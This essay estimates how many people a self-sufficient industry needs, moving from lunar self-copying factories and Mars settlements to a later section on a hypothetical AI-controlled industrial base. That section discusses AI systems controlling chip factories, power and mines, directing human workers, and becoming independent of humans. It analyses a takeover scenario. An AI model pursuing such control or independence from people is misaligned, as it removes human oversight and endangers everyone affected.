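Even at 99.9 per cent closure, the industry would not be self-sufficient. If imports stopped, the factories could build new copies only until they ran out of stored parts. They could strip some factories to keep others going, perhaps for a long time, but the industry would shrink.

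A space project that gets most of its material from the Moon may still need large imports from Earth. According to the National Space Society, one design for a space factory would make about 100,000 tons of parts a year for solar power satellites. The finished satellites would be roughly 90 per cent lunar material, but the project would use 7,800 tons of materials and components from Earth each year.

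### From imported machines to local chips

In 2013 Philip Metzger, a physicist then at NASA, and his colleagues published a model of a space industry that starts small and eventually stops relying on imports. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes the model. It begins with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that cannot copy itself: five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanlike assembly robots. Each generation then makes the next. The second is cruder than the first and 2.5 times as heavy, because the early lunar alloys are poor.

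| Generation | Human role | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators on Earth or at a lunar outpost control the machines | Imported inside complete machines |
| 2 | Operators control the machines remotely | Mostly imported, with some crude local components later |
| 3 | Remote control, with experiments in autonomy | 90% local, but with imported chips |
| 4 | Close supervision and some remote control | 95% local; work begins on chip-making machines |
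| 5 | Loose supervision | 99% local, including chips |
| 6 | Almost none | 100% local |

In the slower of Metzger and colleagues' two main cases, launching 12 tonnes in total produces a lunar industry of 156 tonnes and 60 robots. In the faster case, launching 41 tonnes produces an industry of 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots. Imports grow exponentially if the Moon never makes its own electronics, so Metzger and colleagues aim for full closure.

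The percentages for local electronics are targets entered into the model, so the results show how much a lunar chip industry would save, but not whether the machines could build one.

The growth rate depends heavily on the printers. Metzger and colleagues assume that each makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms, but the team expected casting and other methods to make up the difference. Turyshev calculated that the first set of equipment would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year on the original assumptions, but 2.24 tonnes if the printers made 0.1 kilograms an hour, power was available 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, and a fifth of the parts were rejected.

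The second generation's basic set weighs about 19 tonnes, so at the lower output it would take more than eight years to make instead of about nine months. If machines lasted ten years and later sets took as long to make, the industry could barely replace its machines as they wore out, let alone grow.

The model also leaves out the cost of the operators, even though Metzger and colleagues expect to need a growing workforce on Earth until the machines become autonomous. A rough calculation of how many people the faster case could involve assumes that 100,000 robots work all year and that each operator works 2,000 hours a year. The second and third rates of help come from Turyshev's examples for a fleet of 100 robots.

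| Human help per robot | Full-time operators |
|---|---|
| Continuous control | 438,000 |
| 30 minutes a day | About 9,100 |
| 5 minutes a day | About 1,500 |
| 30 minutes every 100 days | About 90 |

If the base lost contact with Earth, these people would have to be on the Moon already, along with everyone needed to support them. A robot that needs five minutes of human help a day is highly automated, but 100,000 such robots would still need enough people to populate a small town.

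### What engineers have demonstrated

Engineers have tested many of the separate steps, mostly on a small scale. In October 2026, Turyshev reviewed the evidence:

- **Materials:** Experiments on Earth have extracted oxygen and mixed metals from imitation lunar soil in molten salt at 950 °C. Engineers still have to choose usable alloys and may have to refine the metals further.
- **Fabrication:** A 180-kilogram printer on the International Space Station had produced four metal samples by July 2026. In a separate test in vacuum and reduced gravity, 69 of 70 attempted laser welds succeeded.
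- **Assembly:** In a NASA project called ARMADAS, three robots on Earth built a metre-scale structure from repeated units in about 100 hours of operation.
- **Repair:** Controllers on the ground use a robot called Dextre to replace equipment outside the space station, including batteries of about 100 kilograms. Nobody has demonstrated a fleet of robots that maintains itself.

These results make an automated factory more plausible, but in most of them people supplied finished materials or parts. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) found the same limitation in earlier self-replicating hardware, which only assembled prefabricated parts. They designed a probe of less than 100 kilograms that could copy about 70 per cent of its mass but would need imported microchips. The machines then available for printing solar cells and electronics weighed more than 100 kilograms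 each, so the probe could not have carried one.

Electric motors are closer to local production than chips are. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes a motor whose parts were printed and then assembled by hand. It worked, but performed poorly because the printed coils could not fit enough wire. A preprint, *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication*, reports better results from a printer that can make motors, electromagnetic actuators and memory. Earlier self-replicating printers made only structural parts.

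The printed memory also shows why chips are hard to replace. The working version is mechanical and stores 1,639 bits per gram. NASA's team estimated that a description of the lunar factory would take 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes. The printed mechanical memory needed to store it would weigh 166 tonnes, more than the factory itself. The team thought it had probably greatly overestimated the computing needs, but even a tenth as much memory would weigh 17 tonnes.

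### The cheapest mix of people and machines

Handmer objects to full automation mainly because of its cost. He expects the cost of most processes to follow a U-shaped curve as they become more mechanised, falling at first as machines replace slow manual work, then rising as engineers try to automate the awkward tasks that remain. His cordless drill cost $26 because a person aims it, maintains it and notices when something goes wrong. The Curiosity rover cost $2 billion, and its drill has sometimes been out of action for a year at a time. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rover does much more than drill, but it shows how much design work a person with a cheap tool can save.

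He also thinks people are needed to find and fix problems nobody foresaw. When a company starts producing a new car, its staff build the first ones by hand so they can correct faults while this is still cheap. Robots, which work faster but adapt less well to surprises, take over later.

The argument from cost shows that people can be useful, but not that a base needs them. Handmer accepts that scarce labour on Mars will push the cheapest mix of labour and automation close to the limits of what can be automated. In a base cut off from Earth, a worker would also need air, food and eventually a successor, so having no people could be cheapest if the machines were good enough.

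Unforeseen faults are a more serious problem. Turyshev gives an example of two robots that can repair each other and each fail about once every five years. Cutting the repair time from 48 hours to 6 makes it eight times less likely that both are broken at once. But if a shared fault, such as a software error, also disables both robots once in a thousand years, the faster repairs reduce the total risk by only about a quarter. Adding identical robots would not help much against such a fault. People might help, because a software error would not disable them, but robots with a different design and software might help too.

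Handmer still expects automation to keep shrinking the critical population. He suggests it could fall by another factor of three in the ten years after it reaches a million. If the number of settlers grew tenfold in that time, there would be enough people for about thirty self-sufficient cities. If the critical population kept falling a hundredfold every 40 years, as in his scenario, it would reach about 100 people 80 years after it reached a million. Handmer doesn't extend his forecast that far, and the decline might well slow before then, because the last jobs left for people would probably be the hardest to automate.

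## How the product list and economies of scale move the estimate

The published estimates are easier to compare if they all go into one calculation. None of their authors made the one below, and it is only an illustration. Let N be the population, W the number of workers its industry needs, p the share of people who work, and c the number of workers needed for household labour, as a share of the population. The workers have to cover both kinds of work, so

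pN = W + cN, which gives N = W ÷ (p − c)

If half of the people work (p = 0.5) and household labour takes 30 per cent of the population (c = 0.3), a fifth of the residents can work in industry, so the settlement needs five residents for each industrial worker. If every production line also has a minimum crew of 20, a settlement with 1,000 lines needs 20,000 industrial workers and 100,000 residents. With 10,000 lines it needs a million residents, and with a million lines it needs 100 million.

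The next table starts from the case with 10,000 lines and a million people, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | A lower result | A higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production lines | 10,000 | 100,000 people with 1,000 lines | 100 million people with a million lines |
| Minimum crew | 20 | 100,000 people with crews of 2 | 5 million people with crews of 100 |
| Share at work (p) | 0.5 | About 670,000 people at 0.6 | 2 million people at 0.4 |
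| Household labour (c) | 0.3 | 500,000 people at 0.1 | 4 million people at 0.45 |

The number of lines matters most, because it is by far the least certain input. Crew size comes second. The two shares usually change the estimate by only a factor of a few, but they can make self-sufficiency impossible. If c is as large as p, household labour occupies every worker, and no population is large enough, however short the product list is.

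The formula treats W as fixed, but some industrial work, such as making boots, grows with the population. Like household labour, that work reduces the share of people available for the minimum crews. If it took another 10 per cent of the population, the settlement would need ten residents for each worker in those crews instead of five.

### Where the estimates differ

Salotti's settlement fits the formula fairly well. He counts a quarter of the people as unproductive, so p is 0.75, and on the corrected version of his figures c is about 0.52. That gives 4.3 residents per industrial worker, close to the five in the example. Of his 110 settlers, the equivalent of about 25 work only on energy and industry. At five residents per worker, Handmer's million people would include 200,000 industrial workers, and Stross's lower figure of 100 million would include 20 million. The three therefore disagree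 mainly about W, which is almost a million times larger for Stross than for Salotti.

With crews of 20 and five residents per worker, a million people could run 10,000 lines, and Stross's range would correspond to one million to ten million lines. Salotti divides energy and industry into 12 activities and assigns about two of his 25 workers to each, but one of those activities is the whole chemical industry. If the 12 activities required 50 separate lines with crews of 20, they would need 1,000 workers, and the settlement would need about 4,300 people.

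Household labour also depends on the size of the settlement. With Salotti's exponents, c falls from 0.52 to about 0.35 as the population grows from 110 to 1,000, and the settlement then needs only 2.5 residents per industrial worker. In the growing city that Handmer describes, nearly everyone is a trained adult. If p were 0.9 and c were 0.2, the city would need 1.4 residents per industrial worker. Once immigration stopped and the city had to raise its own children, the ratio might return to five, and the same industry would need 3.5 times as many people.

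A time-use survey of a small, isolated community could measure both shares, provided the community raises its own children and cares for its old people. Antarctic bases and submarines would be unsuitable because their crews are working adults who eventually go home.

### Counting products and occupations

Trade statistics are the most obvious source for the number of lines. *Insights in Economical Complexity in Spain* (2015) sorts the exports of Spanish provinces into 4,507 products, close to the 4,468 categories in Iceland's statistics. If each product needed one line with a crew of 20, a settlement would need about 450,000 people. *The "S" Curve Relationship between Export Diversity and Economic Size of Countries* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2011) uses a coarser classification, in which the range of a country's exports levels off at about 900 categories. The same calculation would then give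 about 90,000 people. The difference comes almost entirely from how finely statisticians divide the same kinds of goods.

Neither number is a count of production lines. A category such as medicines can cover hundreds of chemical processes, while one machine shop can make goods in dozens of categories. A settlement would also have no use for many of the products. Trade statistics therefore don't rule out either 1,000 lines or 100,000.

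Counts of occupations have the same problem. The American classification had 811 occupations in 2010, whereas Handmer writes of tens of thousands of jobs. Bettencourt, Samaniego and Youn (2012), in *Professional diversity and the productivity of cities*, argue that there is no objective number of professions in a large city, because it depends on how finely one separates similar jobs. They fitted a curve to the number of official occupations in each American metropolitan area:

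occupations = 686 × x ÷ (1 + x), where x = (workers ÷ 148,000)^0.84

This gives about 290 occupations for an area with 100,000 workers and 570 for one with a million. The curve flattens in large cities because the number of official categories is limited. Bettencourt and colleagues compared coarser and finer versions of the classification and estimated that, without this limit, the number of occupations would keep growing as the number of workers to the power 0.84. Doubling the workforce would then increase the number of occupations by 79 per cent (they give about 85 per cent).

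*Scaling Laws for Function Diversity and Specialization* (Yang, Holehouse and colleagues, 2022) found a different pattern. In its data for 422 American metropolitan areas, each doubling of the workforce adds about 89 occupations. In Norwegian companies and American federal agencies, the number of occupations grows roughly as the square root of the number of staff, because large organisations mostly hire more people for jobs they already have.

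An economy cut to a hundredth of its workers would keep a tenth of its occupations under the square-root rule, but only 2 per cent with an exponent of 0.84. A fairly small industrial base would therefore be much more plausible under the square-root rule.

However, both studies describe how many people employers hire, not how many they would need to preserve each skill. The cities also trade with each other. The data that Bettencourt and colleagues used seem to leave out occupations with fewer than 30 workers in a city, and those small occupations matter most for a settlement with three or four people per skill. A better study would list everything each worker in an isolated town can do, including second trades, and then identify the skills the town could not lose.

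### Population, exports and capabilities

Economists have also tried to infer what a country can make from data on its exports. In economic complexity research, a *capability* is something a country must have locally to make a product, such as a particular skill, a power grid or a working legal system. *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009) assumes that a country can make a product only if it has every capability the product requires.

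Under this assumption, a few missing capabilities can rule out many products. If a product requires 50 capabilities and a country has a 95 per cent chance of having each one, the chance that it has all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent, the chance rises to 61 per cent. A settlement with nearly every capability it needs might therefore still be unable to make most of its complex products.

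Hidalgo and Hausmann counted a product as one of a country's significant exports if it made up at least as large a share of that country's exports as of world trade. Malaysia and Pakistan each had 104 such products, but an average of 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. This suggests that Malaysia's products were harder to make. Hidalgo and Hausmann think Pakistan's wide range of exports probably reflects its large population and not a sophisticated economy. Handmer's list of the thirty most populous countries gives Pakistan 197 million people. Malaysia is not on the list, so its population must be less than a quarter of Pakistan's. Pakistan's larger population seems to have given it more simple industries, but not the difficult ones.

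The results of Hu and colleagues also suggest that population is a poor guide to how many product categories a country exports. They fitted a curve relating the number of categories to the size of the economy. On that curve, an economy of $10 billion exports about 190 categories, one of $100 billion about 570, and one of $1 trillion about 830. In 1995 Iran was below the midpoint of the curve, while New Zealand, with far fewer people, was above it. The curve gives the same number of categories for a country of 40 million people producing $25,000 each as for a country of a billion people producing $1,000 each, because both have a total output of $1 trillion.

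Exports are still an indirect measure, because countries rely on imported parts and don't export everything they could make. To learn how many people a complete industry needs, researchers would have to trace the parts, materials and machines behind each product and count the products a country could make if all imports stopped.

The assumption that every capability is essential may also be too strict. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) uses it in its basic model but describes a variant in which one capability can replace another. In the example with a 61 per cent chance of success, a second, independent way to make the product would raise the chance to 84 per cent. Capabilities can also serve several industries at once, as they do in the model in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025). People who can machine steel accurately can help make pumps,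 engines and presses. Multiplying the number of lines by the crew for each would then count some people several times.

### The cost of small factories

The estimates also depend on how much efficiency an industry loses when it is small. Engineers often predict the cost of a plant from a similar plant of a different size:

cost of new plant ÷ cost of known plant = (new capacity ÷ known capacity)^E

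Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* (2000) puts E between 0.6 and 0.75. The lower value gives the "six-tenths rule". Geometry partly explains this range. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* points out that manufacturers make most vessels from flat material. Doubling every dimension of a tank lets it hold eight times as much but takes only four times as much sheet metal, which corresponds to an exponent of two thirds.

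By the same rule, a small settlement's plants cost more per tonne of capacity. A plant with a hundredth of the capacity costs about 6 per cent as much, which is about six times as much per tonne. If E is 0.75, the cost per tonne is about three times as high. *Scaling Relations in Modular Process Design* (2019) shows that technologies that scale up well scale down poorly, and vice versa. The best process for a settlement may therefore be one that large companies on Earth have good reason to avoid because it scales up poorly.

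Salotti assumes stronger economies of scale than the six-tenths rule implies. With his usual exponent for industry, total work grows as the population to the power 0.4, compared with 0.6 under the rule. If energy and industrial work followed the rule, his minimum would rise from 110 people to about 400. But the rule describes the cost of building a plant, and the hours needed to run it may scale quite differently.

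Many small plants can be cheaper than one large one if manufacturers make enough of them to learn from experience. Weber and Snowden-Swan, in *The Economics of Numbering-up a Chemical Process Enterprise*, use a standard learning curve:

cost of the nth copy = cost of the first × n^(−a)

The exponent a is 0.15 if costs fall by 10 per cent with each doubling of experience, which is typical of plants built on site, and 0.32 if they fall by 20 per cent, the average in a survey of more than 40 chemical processes. Their example is a small plant that turns sewage sludge or manure into ten barrels of oil a day. They estimate that the first plant would cost about $1.7 million and the 1,500th about $550,000 at the 10 per cent rate or $160,000 at the 20 per cent rate, though they call the underlying costs highly uncertain.

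*Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues, 2013) argues that savings from mass production generally match the capital savings from building larger units. To match the six-tenths rule, costs would have to fall by 24 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, which is faster than the average in the survey. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.6, a 19 per cent fall would be enough, so the claim is plausible for some processes but not all.

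A settlement would get little of either benefit. It might need only ten small chemical plants, and even with the faster learning, the tenth would cost half as much as the first. It would help to start with designs that manufacturers on Earth had already improved, but the settlers would have to remember how to build them. Weber and Snowden-Swan note well-documented cases of industries forgetting what they had learned. A settlement that built a certain plant once every twenty years would be at particular risk.

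The gains from size also run out eventually. In data from the USDA Economic Research Service, doubling the output of one of the largest plants in 1992 would have raised its costs by about 97 per cent, so growing further would barely have lowered its cost per unit. If that is common in other industries, a settlement might not need enormous factories to be efficient, but a very small settlement would still have higher unit costs.

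Labour matters most for a settlement. Dahlgren and colleagues conclude from their study of American power generation that large units are cheaper to operate mainly because they need fewer workers, and that cheap automation can remove this advantage. To check this for other industries, researchers could compare the hours worked in large and small plants that make the same product with similar automation. Cost figures would not be enough, because they also include materials and interest.

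### Minimum crews and general-purpose workshops

The crew of 20 in the example is an assumption, and a crew's size depends a good deal on whether its line can stop. Keeping one post staffed at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, or between four and five people working 2,000 hours each, so a crew of 20 covers four or five posts around the clock. If the line can shut down every night and weekend, four or five people can run it, and a settlement made up of such lines would need about a quarter as many people. Each line would produce less, though, and restarting a hot process would use extra energy and add wear.

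Automation can reduce crews further. Handmer mentions machines that place hundreds of thousands of components an hour on phone circuit boards with nominal supervision. But the settlement also has to make and repair those machines, including their motors, sensors and computers. Cutting the average crew from 20 to 5 reduces the population only if the extra equipment less than quadruples the number of production lines. None of the population estimates shows whether automation would save more workers than it adds, which may be the most important practical question about it.

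A settlement can also do without a separate production line for most products. Suppose a worker in a general-purpose workshop takes an hour to make a part, while a dedicated line makes thousands an hour but needs a full-time crew of 20, or 40,000 hours of labour a year. Below about 40,000 parts a year, the workshop uses less labour. If each resident needs one part a year, a town of 10,000 should use the workshop and a city of a million should build the line. Counting a full crew for every product therefore overstates the population a small settlement needs.

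With p at 0.5, c at 0.3 and a working year of 2,000 hours, each resident contributes an average of 400 hours of industrial labour a year. If workshops need more than 400 hours to replace what each resident uses up in a year, a settlement of any size cannot keep up with consumption unless it builds more efficient production lines. Salotti's settlers each work nearly 1,200 hours a year on energy and industry, mainly because their working weeks are so long.

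An experiment on Earth would give much better evidence on minimum crews than any of the current guesses. A few dozen people with general-purpose machine tools could try to keep a set of pumps, vehicles and greenhouses working for several years, using only raw materials and what they could make from them. They would record how many hours each product took and which products they could not make.

### Shortening the product list

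Designers can shorten the product list by using standard parts. Four sizes of motor might be enough for forty machines that would otherwise use forty different motors, if the settlers accept some that are larger than necessary. Handmer observes that one contractor can build a modern house in weeks with power tools and prefabricated standard components. But prefabrication moves some of the work to a factory rather than eliminating it, so the saving is largest when many different products use the same component.

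Substitute materials can remove the need for whole mines and refineries, as in NASA's plan to make wires from aluminium instead of copper. Handmer expects that settlers will also find it easier to recycle broken parts into new ones than to start from raw dirt. But unless they recover nearly all the material, they still need a mine for the rest, so recycling reduces the hours of work more than the number of production lines.

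Older designs often need fewer specialised materials and tools. Handmer knows several engineers who have restored antique machine tools, partly because new ones were too expensive. But older methods usually take more labour, so an older lathe that needs no computer suits a settlement with few industries only if its workers have hours to spare and aren't already close to the 400-hour limit.

A settlement needs fewer crews if its workers know several trades. If each crew runs five lines in turn, the settlement with 10,000 lines needs 200,000 people instead of a million. Handmer wants settlers to rotate through different kinds of work as demand changes over the 26 months between launch windows. Hidalgo and Hausmann illustrate how flexible the division of labour can be with road building, which is done by a small team of specialists with machines in the United States and by more workers with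 fewer special skills in poorer countries. Five similar trades are easier to learn than five unrelated ones, so the saving is probably smaller for surgery or chip-making than for metalwork.

### The tools that make the tools

The machines that make these products lengthen the list again, as they do for a self-copying factory. If each item adds r new kinds of item on average, the full list is the original list divided by 1 − r. The table starts with 1,000 products that the settlers use directly, and assumes a separate production line for each item, crews of 20 and five residents per worker.

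| New items added by each item (r) | Full list | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | 10 million |

Halving the number of products people use directly halves the population, but reducing r from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. To keep their numbers down, settlers should therefore worry less about luxuries than about products that need unusual tools. A luxury made on existing machines adds almost nothing to the product list, while one essential medicine might require a new branch of the chemical industry.

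General-purpose machine tools help because they can make parts for many other machines, including replacements for some of their own. Shared tools should also make r fall as an industry grows, because later products can use more of the equipment that already exists. If so, the first thousand lines would be much harder to complete than the next thousand, except for products with unusual needs, such as computer chips.

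Engineers could measure r directly by choosing a simple machine, such as a water pump, and listing its parts and materials and every tool needed to make them. They would then do the same for the tools, and continue until a round added nothing new. If successive rounds added 100, 80 and 64 items, r would be about 0.8. Repeating this for a greenhouse, a vehicle and a computer would show how much their lists overlap. The work would be slow, but it would base the least certain number in the calculation on an actual count.

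## From a Mars city to an AI-controlled industrial base

Suppose AI systems control the chip factories, power stations, mines and robots in part of the world, people there still do some of the work, and nobody outside will trade with them. The critical population of this industrial base is the number of workers it needs, plus the people who look after those workers and the people they support.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described a more demanding case. She calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. This means the critical human population is zero and the AI population must be able to grow. The base considered here can use human workers and only has to replace its equipment as fast as it wears out. Cotra thinks something like this base is plausible, with AI systems firmly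 in control of the world while people still do important physical work.

### What Earth makes easier and harder

Being on Earth lowers the number of people the base would need. The air is breathable, water is usually nearby, and miners can work outdoors without spacesuits. That alone should save a lot of labour, given that Handmer expects outdoor work to be much harder on Mars. He also calls food nearly trivial to grow on Earth. The base would start with existing roads, mines, power lines and factories, so it would have some years to learn how to replace them.

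Ores are free only if the base controls the land they are in. *The Silicon Leash*, by a blogger who writes as dnhkng, reports that China does 60 to 70 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining and 85 to 90 per cent of the processing. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied about half of the neon pure enough for chipmaking. A base confined to one country would have to find substitutes for some materials or use poorer deposits, and both take labour.

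An AI-controlled base needs computers, which raises the number. Its managers and many of its experts are programs, so the base fails if its chips fail. Salotti's settlers do without computers, and in Handmer's order they are the last product to be manufactured.

Handmer expected a Mars city to need at least basic chip factories. Basic chips can control a pump, but today's leading AI systems run on large numbers of advanced ones. To make those, manufacturers need machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, and according to dnhkng it spent 17 years and over €6 billion developing the technology. The base might inherit the designs and some working machines, but it would eventually have to build replacements.

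An AI-controlled industrial base would need far fewer kinds of chip than the world buys. In 2025, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, using 305 technologies. A base with no customers might manage with a few dozen products: a processor, memory, and simpler chips for networks, sensors and motors. It could also use older designs if it had enough electricity to run more chips.

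### What the workers would need to know

A Mars city needs enough people to preserve its knowledge, whereas an AI-controlled base could keep much of that knowledge in software. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy Lee, Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them what to do. Handmer imagines construction crews on Mars getting remote help from Earth, with instructions shown on a display in front of their eyes. That help would arrive after a long delay, but a nearby AI system could correct a worker in the middle of a task.

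This would reduce the need for students and teachers. In the calculation based on Stross's example, they add 28 people for every 100 experts, so doing without them would cut the total by 22 per cent. The larger reduction would come from not needing separate experts for each skill, such as the 4,500 specialists in the hypothetical settlement with 3,000 skills. If anyone could do any job under instruction, the base would need only enough people to cover the hours of work.

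How close it could get to this depends partly on how much knowledge is written down. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and an AI system in control of the company could presumably read them. But the research group AI Impacts argues that much of the knowledge in the chip supply chain exists only in engineers' minds and is passed on through apprenticeship and experience. According to dnhkng, TSMC gave the American engineers for its Arizona factory 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan. Engineers who refused to cooperate could withhold this knowledge.

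Losing some of this know-how might not stop production. By dnhkng's figures, over 90 per cent of TSMC's most advanced chips worked in 2025, compared with about 50 per cent of Samsung's, although both companies use the same ASML equipment. If so, Samsung has to make about 1.8 times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. A base with similar gaps in its knowledge would still be able to make chips, though with more effort.

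Manual work is harder to replace with software. The International Energy Agency (IEA) classes over half of the world's energy workers as applied technical staff, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers, compared with a quarter of workers across the economy. It finds that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for them in construction, operation and maintenance, where most of the work is manual. Even if software did every other job in the industry, more than half of the workforce would remain, and any further reduction would have to come from robots.

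### Automating the city of a million

The formula from the previous section, N = W ÷ (p − c), gives a rough idea of how much robots could reduce the number of people needed. The table is only an illustration. It starts from the invented city of a million people, with 200,000 industrial workers, and keeps the share of people who work (p) at 0.5.

| Industrial work done by AI and robots | Household labour (c) | Industrial workers | Residents |
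|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 90% | 0.3 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 20,000 | About 43,000 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 2,000 | About 4,300 |

In the last two rows, machines also do 90 per cent of the household labour. Even with no household labour, a settlement with 20,000 industrial workers would have 40,000 residents, because half of the people are too young, too old or too ill to work. Automating household labour can therefore cut the population by a factor of 2.5 at most, whereas raising industrial automation from 90 to 99 per cent cuts it tenfold.

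The calculation leaves out the work of building and maintaining the robots. If this increased the amount of industrial work by half, automating 90 per cent of the new total would leave 30,000 workers and 150,000 residents.

If each production line needs a minimum crew, the base needs a minimum population however high the average level of automation is. Suppose 1,000 lines still need a crew of 20 each. The base then needs 20,000 workers and, with c at 0.3, 100,000 residents, even if robots do 99 per cent of the work. The lines would stop without these crews, although the crews would be busy for only a tenth of their working hours.

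For this reason, "90 per cent automated" can describe different industries. The original 200,000 workers run 10,000 lines in crews of 20. If robots take over 9,000 lines completely, the other 1,000 keep their 20,000 workers. If robots do nine tenths of the work on every line, each line keeps two people, and the total is again 20,000. But if every line needed someone present at all hours, which takes between four and five people per line, the base would need about 44,000 workers.

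Lee applies the same reasoning to distance. He expects robots to do 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person on site for the rest, so if the base needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Mines on different continents cannot share a repair crew the way neighbouring factories can. The base could therefore need fewer people if it concentrated its industry in a few places, though it might have to accept poorer ores.

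### How many people make chips and electricity today

Current employment is a less arbitrary starting point than an invented 200,000. In the table below, TSMC's figure comes from Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TPE:2330)* (2026), and those for the other chip companies come from the same site. The lithography figure is from ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, and the US semiconductor total is from AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), which uses government statistics. The industry association SEMI says it connects 1.5 million professionals, and Balkan Green Energy News reports the IEA's total for electricity employment.

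| Group | People | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 76,907 | Make chips for other companies |
| Intel | 85,100 | Design and make processors |
| Micron | 53,000 | Make memory |
| Nvidia | 42,000 | Design AI chips |
| ASML | Over 44,000 | Build lithography machines |
| American chip and electronic component manufacturing | 368,400 | Make chips and other components |
| SEMI's network | 1.5 million | Design and make chips, equipment and materials |
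| Electricity worldwide | 22.6 million | Generate, transmit, distribute and store power |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. Some of Intel's and Micron's employees also belong in the American total. SEMI's figure describes the association's reach and isn't a census, but it probably includes many people from the rows above, and it is the only one that covers materials such as specialised chemicals and gases. The electricity total seems to include people who make wind turbines and build new power stations. The IEA counts the mining of copper, lithium, cobalt and nickel separately, under energy supply.

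TSMC, Micron, Nvidia and ASML, which cover chipmaking, memory, design and lithography, together employ about 216,000 people. It is a coincidence that this is close to the 200,000 in the illustration. ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers, and all four depend on power, chemicals and metals that other people produce.

For a broader estimate, suppose that SEMI's 1.5 million is roughly the number of people in the chip industry. If the base uses 2 per cent of the world's electricity and needs the same share of the world's electricity workers, that adds about 450,000, for a total of 1.95 million industrial workers. At five residents per worker, the base would have nearly 10 million people.

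An older American study suggests a higher number. According to I-Connect007's *SIA, Oxford Economics Analyze Semiconductor Workforce in the United States*, 277,000 jobs in the chip industry supported another 1.6 million American jobs, almost six each. At the same ratio, SEMI's 1.5 million would bring the total to about 10 million workers, or 20 million people if half of the population worked. Applying the five-to-one ratio as well would count household labour twice, since studies of this kind usually include the shops and services that chip workers use. The American study leaves out jobs in other countries, so its ratio may be too low for a base that cannot import anything.

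Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. The calculation gives a similar result, but it is so rough that it adds little support.

If the base would otherwise need 1.95 million workers, automating 90 per cent of the work would leave about a million residents, and automating 99 per cent would leave about 100,000. Minimum crew sizes could again keep the number higher. If the base needed one product from each of ASML's suppliers, and each product still took a crew of 20, those crews would total 102,000 workers, or about half a million residents. Many of the suppliers probably overlap or provide things the base could do without, but they also have suppliers of their own, which this estimate leaves out.

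### Why the headcounts are neither a floor nor a ceiling

A base could probably manage with fewer people than these industries employ. TSMC and Intel both develop manufacturing processes, and Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all design chips, but a base might need only one team for each task. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, 14 per cent of its sales, and a base that did not need better machines could do without much of this work. Manufacturing Business Technology's *ASML Makes Record $11.5 Billion Profit, Plans to Cut 1,700 Jobs* reports that the company planned cuts, mainly in its technology and IT departments, to become more efficient. The 1,700 jobs are about 4 per cent of its workforce. ASML planned these cuts while expecting to grow, which shows that it employs more people than the technical minimum.

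The headcounts also leave out a lot of necessary work. Few of the people in the table build trucks, robots or factory buildings, and some of the necessary industries would be hard to shrink. The makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits, also supply carmakers and manufacturers of medical devices. As dnhkng points out, a company that lost those customers might close the product line instead of making small amounts for AI chips alone. The base could run the line at a loss, but it would still have to staff it.

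Some materials would add relatively few workers. The large steelworks Handmer uses as an example employs 16,000 people and produces about three million tonnes a year. At that rate, a base that used 300,000 tonnes a year would need about 1,600 steelworkers, or somewhat more if its smaller plant were less efficient.

The same arithmetic fails for lithography. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, or one for every 82 employees. By this ratio, a base that needed five systems a year would need only 410 people to build them. That is almost certainly far too few, because building five machines a year takes nearly as many kinds of specialist as building 500.

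The starting number is also rising. SEMI projects that the semiconductor industry will need about a million more skilled workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. Most would presumably serve growing demand, so a base that only replaced worn-out chips would not need a matching increase.

### How chip lifetimes change the number

A base with a large stock of chips could survive for some time without making new ones. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems, at about five to seven years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs failed after 2.8 years on average. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years, so 0.3 may be too high for a good batch.

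*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error data from a newer system that includes A100 and H100 processors. It estimates that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to handle GPU failures. This spare capacity covers for processors that are out of service, some of which may return to work, so the estimate does not give the share that must be replaced each year.

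The next table shows how quickly a stock of chips would shrink without replacements, if every chip were in use and the failure rate stayed constant.

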